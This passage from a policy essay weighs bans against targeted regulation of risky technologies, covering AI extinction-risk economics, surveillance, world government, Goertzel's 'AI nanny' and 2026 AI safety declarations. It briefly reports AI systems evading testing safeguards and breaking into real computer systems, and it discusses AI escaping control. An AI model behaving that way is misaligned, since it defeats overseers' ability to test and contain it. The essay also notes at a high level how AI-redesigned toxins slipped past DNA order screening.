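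Under these assumptions, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a two-in-three chance of enormous wealth. On the same scale, wellbeing is 6 today and would be 10 after 40 years. The gamble's expected wellbeing is two-thirds of 10, or about 6.7, which is higher than today's level.

The answer is very different if extra consumption loses its value faster, so that risk aversion is above 1, its level under log utility. If risk aversion is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Wellbeing today is still 6, but it can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. A person should therefore refuse immediate infinite wealth if it came with a more than one-in-seven chance of extinction. The value of a year of life also rises much faster as people get richer, so it reaches 10 sooner.

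| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

These figures all assume a yearly risk of 1 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, society should switch the AI off at once, even with log utility, because the expected loss in the first year is 2 per cent of six years' consumption. That is 12 per cent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 per cent gain. The turning point is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent. Nobody can currently estimate the danger from AI precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that level. Jones calls his own two figures "completely made up".

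Jones found one important exception to the cautious result. If AI also led to treatments that greatly lengthened life, a large risk of extinction could be worth taking even at high risk aversion, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra goods. If AI could raise the remaining life expectancy of everyone now alive from 40 years to 80, someone who wanted only to maximise those people's expected years of life would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 per cent. Someone who also cared about later generations would accept much less, since extinction would prevent those generations from living. The exception gives some mathematical support to More's view that defeating ageing was worth taking risks for.

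Jones also shows why reasonable people might disagree about AI. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so a poor person has more reason to gamble on growth. With risk aversion of 2, somebody who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for the same growth. A worldwide ban that suited rich countries might therefore not suit poor ones. However, this assumes that poor people would share in the growth, and they would face the risk of extinction even if they did not.

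### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

AI has not yet produced growth anywhere near the 10 per cent in Jones's example, but its recent scientific results are impressive. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under given limits. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in the field. But these are mathematical proofs rather than medical treatments, and it may be years before results like them improve anyone's life.

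The economic gains from AI so far are modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, and described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

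Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap, because people benefit from a new technology only after they build products with it and change how they work. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Small gains today are therefore poor evidence that AI's eventual benefits will be small. But if benefits take decades to spread, society would keep gaining from existing models for years after a halt in the development of new ones.

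Supporters of a halt can add that a temporary one only postpones most benefits. Suppose AI would lead to a treatment that saves 500,000 lives a year, and a moratorium delays it by ten years. Five million people would die who would otherwise have lived, and for them the loss is permanent, as More would insist, but everyone who falls ill later would still get the treatment. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. In Jones's example, a pause that halved the yearly risk would raise the chance of surviving 40 years of rapid growth from 67 to 82 per cent.

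A pause does this only if people use the time to make the technology safer. If safety researchers need to study more advanced systems to make progress, or if careless developers carry on while careful ones stop, the danger may be just as great when work resumes, despite the five million deaths.

Supporters of a permanent ban cannot give the same reply, because the benefits lost to a ban grow every year it lasts. This matters little for mirror organisms, since chemists can make mirror-image medicines without them. It matters much more for superintelligence. When risk aversion is 2 or more, treatments that greatly lengthen life are the only benefit in Jones's calculations that could justify a large risk, and nobody knows whether researchers could develop them with existing AI.

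## The case against a ban: state power and the nanny-state charge

A ban takes away benefits and also gives officials the power to enforce it. Opponents often object to a "nanny state", by which they may mean either paternalism, in which the state protects competent adults from their own choices, or overreach, in which the state watches and coerces people more than its purpose can justify. A ban on kits for altering your own genes would be paternalistic even if customs officers could enforce it by checking parcels. Mirror bacteria are different because a leak could kill people who had nothing to do with the work, so banning them would not be paternalistic, but enforcing the ban might mean inspecting biology laboratories worldwide.

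### Paternalism and the harm principle

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may try to talk him out of a foolish choice but may not punish him for it.

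The principle protects a man who injects himself with an untested gene to build muscle, provided the gene can't spread to anyone else. It also protects a customer who buys a face cream containing nanoparticles after reading a clear warning. Jonas was troubled by greatly extended lifespans, but Mill would not see that as a reason to stop an adult from taking an anti-ageing drug.

The protection ends when other people bear the risk. The muscle gene might travel in a virus that infects the man's family, and the nanoparticles might wash into a river. Parents who choose genes for an embryo are deciding for somebody who can't consent. A ban on making contagious mirror bacteria or superintelligent systems is no more paternalistic than a ban on drunk driving, because a bacterium that spread or a system that escaped control could kill people on the other side of the world who never agreed to the experiment.

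A ban could still be unwise. Almost everything people do puts others at some small risk, and Mill thought society could intervene in such cases, not that it always should. He accepted a law that made sellers of poison label the bottle and record the buyer's name and purpose, but he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would obstruct poison's innocent uses. A ban on all biotechnology would be open to the same objection, since it would stop the man with the muscle gene along with the terrorist.

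### Bostrom's urn

The charge of overreach is harder to answer. Bostrom, the philosopher who has done most to show how much power might be needed, does not oppose that power. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

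Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. The American government might have banned physics research, but the excluded students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have discovered the secret independently. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments would have responded after the first few cities had been destroyed by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and perhaps executing offenders on the spot.

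His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

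Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops every attempt, in every country |
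| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | A few powerful states have strong reasons to attack | Global government able to restrain states |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Rules that every state has to enforce |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody foresees the danger | More caution, if others don't rush ahead |

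Bostrom considers near-total surveillance mainly as a response to Type 1. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, if one were easy to get and use, whatever the punishment. That is more than 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, and the police would have to stop each one before the attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its income. A single country that refused, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger all the others, so some global authority would have to compel it.

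Bostrom counts the danger from new technology as one reason for surveillance and global government, but he doesn't recommend creating them and leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger. He also opposes a general ban on new technology, because he considers it unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He would give up only particularly dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply. In his scheme, surveillance and global government would make it safe for research to continue.

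But a ban on something that anyone could make at home would need the same surveillance, which is awkward for Joy. As long as only a few expert teams could make something, the authorities would need to watch only those teams.

### Other ways out of a vulnerable world

The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously but resists the remedy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", or cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coat. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a small supply of oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole planet alight. Nobody there would suspect this before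 learning a good deal of chemistry. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why he isn't reassured by the fact that humans haven't yet discovered such a recipe.

He still thinks people should be "extremely hesitant" to accept a regime like Bostrom's, and he suspects there are alternatives. He explores "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. He is encouraged that large technology companies seem to have done individuals little harm, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. He also points out that hardly anyone has tried to design surveillance with strong outside oversight. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring the consent of each of several independent bodies before the system can operate.

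The comparison with Apple is not very reassuring. Unlike Apple, which courts can restrain, a world authority would have police who could arrest people, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go. Nielsen offers a goal for designers and admits that reaching it would take extensive work.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a contest essay, proposes faster progress instead. It argues that one invention can make another harmless, as a cheap and effective vaccine would do to an engineered virus. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, one of them a danger and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out before the danger half the time. If they draw five at a time, it comes out before or with the danger 72 per cent of the time. On this model, more inventors working at once make the world safer.

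The calculation depends on every danger having an antidote that works as soon as it is invented. But a vaccine takes time to manufacture and distribute, while a virus spreads by itself. Against nuclear weapons that are easy to make, the essay suggests only stronger buildings and a more scattered population. Its argument about mistaken bans is more persuasive. If one country wrongly forbids research that would have produced an antidote, scientists elsewhere can carry on, but a mistaken worldwide ban stops them all.

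In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people could identify the dangerous ones before developing them. A good map would allow much narrower bans. It might also help an attacker, and it would have gaps, since few people in the 1920s could have guessed that quantum mechanics would contribute to an atomic bomb.

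He also argues that oppression produces people who want to destroy the world. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, though the mechanism is believable. For Type 1 dangers, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one of them or thousands to devastate civilisation. By the same logic, an oppressive state that doubled their number might raise the risk only a little.

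### A tyranny with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the remedy could itself be a catastrophe. In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, didn't last. Defeat in war ended Nazi rule. The Soviet Union and China moderated after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to go on as before. Caplan doesn't think economic failure forced the change, since both regimes were very secure while millions starved.

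He attributes the change largely to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could keep its future leaders from learning this by cutting itself off, but then it would fall behind its neighbours until they could overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would escape both problems, because its officials would have no other country to compare it with and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated.

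Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 at 5 per cent. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He concluded on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government as a protection against catastrophe could be helping to create a greater threat. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview, agrees that the harm would be enormous but rates such a regime less likely than some other catastrophes.

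Caplan admits that his figures involve guesswork, but they illustrate the trade-off. If a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction, moving from many countries to one would add about 25 percentage points of risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, the total over 1,000 years is 63 per cent, and a world government would have to cut the yearly risk by slightly more than half to be worth having. That is a demanding standard, though a government that could prevent most man-made disasters would meet it.

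However, a ban doesn't require a world government. States can sign a treaty and enforce it at home while remaining separate, and on Caplan's figures the danger then stays close to 0.1 per cent. His argument applies fully only if the treaty fails and its supporters demand an authority that can overrule any country that stays out.

Caplan also connects tyranny with genetic enhancement. If parents control it, he expects children to be healthier and cleverer but still varied, because parents want different things. A government might use it to breed obedience, which would solve a dictator's problem of finding loyal successors. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he lowers his estimate to 3 per cent where parents are free to choose and raises it to 10 per cent where governments regulate it extensively. This is a reason to distrust government control over people's genes,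 but less clearly a reason to oppose a ban that also applies to governments.

### The AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed handing enforcement to an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would control a huge force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its programmed goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, by which time people should have learned how to build one safely.

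Goertzel reached this idea reluctantly. He believes that nobody can halt technology by ordinary means, that destruction keeps getting easier, and that human regulators are too slow. He also thinks a permanent halt would be undesirable. The AI nanny he proposes would in effect enforce a 200-year moratorium on the most dangerous work.

Critics asked who would install the AI nanny. Goertzel concedes that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now, or somebody would have to impose it without asking everyone else. Others worried that the nanny would become a dictator. He replies that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue fixed goals would have no reason to change them. He has more trouble answering the objection that its designers might state those goals badly. The nanny is supposed to stay open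 to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its instructions, but it could misunderstand that instruction too. He calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports a more damaging objection from the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a safe superintelligence. If so, the nanny can't provide extra time to solve them. Goertzel thought a machine of limited intelligence would be much easier to control, but he assumed programmers would write its goals in explicitly. He accepted that control might be harder if they poorly understood how the system worked. Today's frontier AI is much closer to that harder case, because developers train it on vast amounts of data and can't simply write in a goal. The nanny would also be so far above human intelligence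 that most proposed bans on superintelligence would cover it.

Both complaints about the nanny state would apply to the nanny. It would put everyone under surveillance, and its inhibition against offending a large majority would not protect an unpopular minority, such as a few people who wanted to alter their own minds.

### Emergency powers and open societies

Supporters of early limits can reply that waiting for a disaster risks worse overreach, because frightened citizens may accept much harsher measures than anyone would propose now. In Bostrom's easy-bomb scenario, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once several cities lay in ruins. He suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by making a hasty and less well-meant one unnecessary. Hughes also wants strong global regulation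 in place before a catastrophe. He notes that the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed led the United States to expand its biological surveillance.

This is a good argument for limits that make a disaster less likely and intrude on few people. It is a weaker argument for creating mass surveillance powers in advance. Bostrom considers a surveillance system that governments would build but leave mostly unused, and he acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism". A later government could activate the system without waiting for a disaster. If a disaster happened anyway, officials might add emergency powers to the ones they already had.

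Fear can also produce bad law before any harm has happened. New Humanist warned in its Winter 2025 edition that people convinced of AI's dangers might dismiss public debate, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries. It noted that even the European Union's AI Act has periodic reviews but no firm expiry date. The powers used to enforce a permanent ban can have expiry dates. Parliaments could keep the ban on mirror bacteria indefinitely but require inspectors to seek a new mandate every few years.

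Hughes also gives a practical reason for protecting freedom. He thinks the main threats come from secret military programmes and groups hidden in closed countries, and that open democracies are better at finding them. Trade unions, campaigners and independent advisers can investigate and raise the alarm, whereas citizens of an authoritarian state may be unable to report even a suspicious pattern of illness. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after the 1972 convention banned such weapons. Caplan's historical evidence supports this view. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people under regimes like his were afraid to pass on bad news. But Caplan adds that such regimes can respond powerfully once they take a danger seriously, as Stalin did when he wanted nuclear weapons.

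Openness works best against large programmes with many employees, any of whom might reveal the work. It is less effective against one person working alone, and it can help that person if scientists publish something dangerous. Bostrom imagines a respectable laboratory publishing a result that a blogger then turns into instructions for mass murder.

### How much watching each technology would need

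The intrusion a ban requires depends on how many people could do the forbidden work and how easily they could hide it.

In biotechnology, much of the burden of regulation could fall on laboratories and their suppliers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. He also suggests that governments could license amateur biologists and check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories. Hughes describes a proposal by the geneticist George Church to fit every DNA-making machine with an electronic locator and program the machine to refuse to make the DNA of dangerous germs. These measures would inconvenience scientists but would not intrude on most people's privacy. They would no longer be enough if an amateur could make a pandemic virus from ordinary materials.

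Inspectors have little to look for yet in molecular manufacturing, because the self-copying machines Joy feared don't exist. Hughes expected dangerous research to fit into very small facilities, much harder to find than a nuclear weapons plant. He mentions a plan to detect the heat of runaway machines by satellite. That would hardly intrude on anyone, but it would find the machines only after they had escaped. Preventing their release might require searches of small workshops, or software locks in every machine able to build them.

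AI has changed most since Hughes wrote. In 2007 he thought the idea of an AI "facility" was irrelevant and that surveillance would have to cover the world's computer networks. Frontier AI now depends on huge data centres and a few chip suppliers, so inspectors could start there. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed monitoring computing power worldwide. The investor Peter Thiel called the proposal a blueprint for totalitarianism and said it might lead to the monitoring of every keystroke. New Humanist said this sounded hyperbolic, but added that the researchers themselves had warned of a threat to civil liberties.

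Thiel's fear is more realistic for models that already exist. Once people have copied a dangerous model onto their own computers, officials can't remove it without searching those computers. A ban on training would therefore intrude least if it began before anyone had built a dangerous model. This adds to Miotti's case for acting while training is still expensive.

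## The case for targeted regulation

The main attraction of targeted regulation is that the less work a government forbids, the fewer people it has to watch and the fewer benefits it gives up. Supporters accept most of Joy's fears, and many would support a ban on mirror bacteria, but they think giving up whole fields of research would be a mistake.

### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil set out this position six months after Joy's essay. He had helped to alert Joy to the dangers and often defended him against sceptics. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) explained that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous designs rather than a whole field such as nanotechnology.

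Kurzweil's main example was a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. It asks nanotechnologists not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggested a ban on machines that carry the instructions for copying themselves. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so an escaped machine could not multiply by itself. Nobody has built such machines yet. Engineered organisms already exist, and biologists can't give them the same safeguard because every cell contains its own DNA.

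Kurzweil thought a ban on nanotechnology would fail because engineers in many industries are trying to make things smaller, for many different purposes. He also expected a ban to push the work underground and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Under a narrow ban, people who wanted to build a forbidden machine would still work in secret, but honest researchers would stay in the field, where they could develop defences and might recognise what the others were doing.

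Kurzweil also quoted, with some embarrassment, Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good. He agreed that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, and used this as an argument against giving up whole fields. But the entanglement is also a problem for his own proposal, which works only if people can separate the dangerous capability from the useful ones. The ability to multiply in the wild is fairly easy to separate, since a machine in a factory doesn't need it. An AI model's ability to find flaws in software is much harder to separate, because defenders and attackers use the same skill.

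Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that society can cope. People had feared that self-copying software would destroy computer networks, but defences improved, and he estimated the damage at much less than a thousandth of the benefits of computing. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. They probably would, but that response could not bring back people an engineered plague had already killed, whereas owners can usually restore an infected computer.

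### Hughes's international agencies

Kurzweil wanted ethical guidelines, regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, but said little about how countries would cooperate. Hughes's 2007 proposal focused on international cooperation.

Hughes argued that governments have never found it politically feasible to prohibit a whole dual-use technology. Scientists and peace activists called for a global renunciation of nuclear weapons after 1945, but the nuclear powers would not give them up, and the growth of nuclear energy meant that any rule had to allow reactors. The UN created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to oversee the safety of nuclear power, and the agency later began investigating states that might be using reactors as cover for a weapons programme. Hughes described this as slight progress, and the only progress he could find.

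This history is good evidence against a ban on all biotechnology, but weaker evidence against a narrow ban like the one on germ weapons, which governments accepted.

Hughes also argued that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would obstruct research on vaccines, antibiotics and detectors for the same germs, while countries that hadn't joined the ban, or were cheating on it, could continue their work. He added that the tools that might produce a weapon may also be needed against natural threats such as a new influenza, a rapid change in climate or an asteroid. He thought that over several decades, renouncing technology might be more dangerous than developing it. These arguments apply mainly to broad bans.

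Hughes found the existing international rules too weak. The Codex Alimentarius, a joint venture of two UN agencies, publishes food safety guidelines that no country has to follow. A Security Council resolution requires every state to keep weapons technology away from terrorists, but by his account most states do not faithfully adapt their laws to such agreements. He wanted new agencies with power to inspect military and private laboratories. Laboratories would have to track dangerous specimens and vet their staff, and national and international authorities would review some kinds of research before publication. A country that refused to cooperate would face economic sanctions and, in the end, military force. A tax on the companies that profit from the risky technologies would fund public spending on safer designs and defences.

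Hughes's doubts about bans also apply to his own plan. The United States and Russia refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites in the 1990s. In 2001 the United States also rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, though it did not leave the convention, as Hughes wrote. Governments that would not let inspectors check on weapons they had already renounced may not admit them to profitable laboratories. Hughes conceded that his agencies might sound as "quixotic" as a ban, but answered that the world had no other choice. A better answer is that parts of his plan would be useful even if the rest failed, since a vaccine fund would save lives whether or not every country joined it.

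### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments that regulate a new technology face a problem of timing, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, they could easily change the technology's course but do not know what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the damage from traffic and exhaust fumes, they had built cities around the car.

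Targeted regulation is meant to let a government learn about a technology's effects without losing the power to control it. An early ban would use that power before the effects are known, while free development would reveal the effects but might leave the government unable to control the technology. Supporters of targeted regulation propose several ways to avoid both problems.

One form of targeted regulation is the staged licence, such as the one that let the company with the nitrogen-supplying bacterium start on a few isolated fields. Each stage provides evidence about the next, and the regulator can refuse to continue before farmers depend on the product. This works if the harm shows up on a small scale and fairly soon. A release of a contagious organism can't be kept small, so it is sensible to stop before anyone builds one.

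Governments can also agree in advance on a trigger, a measurable event that brings stricter rules into force. People may accept such a rule more readily while they don't know whose product it will stop. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The advantage of this compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing a model will need.

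But computing is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose better methods halve the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability each year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the rule would not apply. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more small companies. The bill added duties, including a yearly independent audit, for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, said this would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", but it would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous at low cost from those duties.

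A third answer is to set review dates, whose effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. Delay favours caution when a company must supply good results to keep its licence, but it favours the product when a restriction expires unless a parliament renews it. More's proactionary principle calls for review of restrictions, but a consistent regulator would also put expiry dates on permissions.

None of these measures works without information. A bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to track how well AI systems can research and develop their own successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to "pace" such work. Monitoring is easy to justify because it restricts almost nothing,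 but it helps only if somebody has the power to act on the findings.

### Getting the defences first

Through targeted regulation, governments can also try to speed up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development" in 2002.

A hypothetical example shows how targeted regulation differs from a general halt. Suppose a tool for making new plagues will arrive in ten years and a reliable defence in 15, and each year between them carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those five years is about 10 per cent. A ten-year halt to all biology would delay both the tool and the defence, leaving the gap and the risk unchanged unless something that reduced the risk continued during the halt. If governments instead delayed the tool by three years and brought the defence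 forward by one, the gap would shrink to one year and the risk to 2 per cent.

Companies are unlikely to develop technologies in the right order by themselves. Hughes gave the example of BioShield, a US programme begun in 2004 to encourage vaccines and treatments against germ weapons. Drug companies stayed away because their main customer would be a government buying for a stockpile. He therefore thought defences needed public money.

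Safety can also be part of a product's design. Monsanto considered selling modified crops with sterile seeds, mainly to protect its patents, and environmentalists condemned it. Hughes thought these "Terminator" seeds were the best way to stop modified genes from spreading. They would do much to protect the wetlands from the rice with extra iron and zinc, although poor farmers who save seed from each harvest would have to buy new seed every year.

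The clearest working example is the screening of DNA orders. A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. A company that screens its orders works roughly as follows:

1. Software compares the sequence with a database of genes from dangerous germs and toxins.
2. If nothing matches, the order goes ahead, as nearly all orders do.
3. If there is a match, an expert decides whether the sequence is really dangerous, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones.
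4. If it is, staff check who the customer is and why they want it. A vaccine laboratory may get its order, while a stranger with a private address should not.

Screening DNA orders obstructs very few people and leaves both the knowledge and the technology available, but it has serious gaps. A group of large suppliers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but a customer can go to a company that doesn't. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work, but an attacker can keep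 trying and needs only one working version from the remaining 3 per cent.

Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, with no supplier to check the order. Under Church's 2005 proposal, manufacturers would build controls into these machines, sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Such a law would matter most in the countries with the weakest checks, because an attacker would look for those first.

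Differential development requires telling protective work from dangerous work in advance, which raises Collingridge's problem again. DNA screening is easy to classify because it has hardly any harmful use. Research on how a virus escapes a vaccine is harder to classify, since it could help someone design a better vaccine or a virus that evades vaccines.

### What supporters now ask of AI companies and governments

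In 2007 Hughes found no international rules for AI beyond intellectual property law. By late 2026 many governments had called for such rules, though in non-binding texts.

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded the safeguards used in testing and broken into real computer systems. They asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

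That institution would be a modest version of what Hughes wanted, with a trigger but no stated power to punish. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France.

France organised the next attempt, the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, which both companies and governments signed (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Both agree to work on a common framework for testing, publish non-sensitive findings and develop early-warning systems for serious incidents.

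The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as initial signatories. The Dutch government's list a day later had nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The shutdown promise applies only to what is "within their control", so it can't cover a model that people have already downloaded.

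Google and Meta did sign a separate accord with the White House in September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the companies accepted deadlines for carrying it out. Each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both this accord and the Paris declaration.

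The US government has also gained some control over AI model releases without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called this a licensing system in practice. Such a system lets officials act fast in an emergency. But companies cannot easily know what standard they have to meet, and the public cannot tell whether officials are blocking a model because it is dangerous or because the company is unpopular.

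*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none contains the permanent prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models |
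| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |

None of these measures was law in early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act is law, and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they want to sell in Europe. Some American states also have binding rules. No treaty requires developers to have frontier models tested before release.

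### Capture and delay

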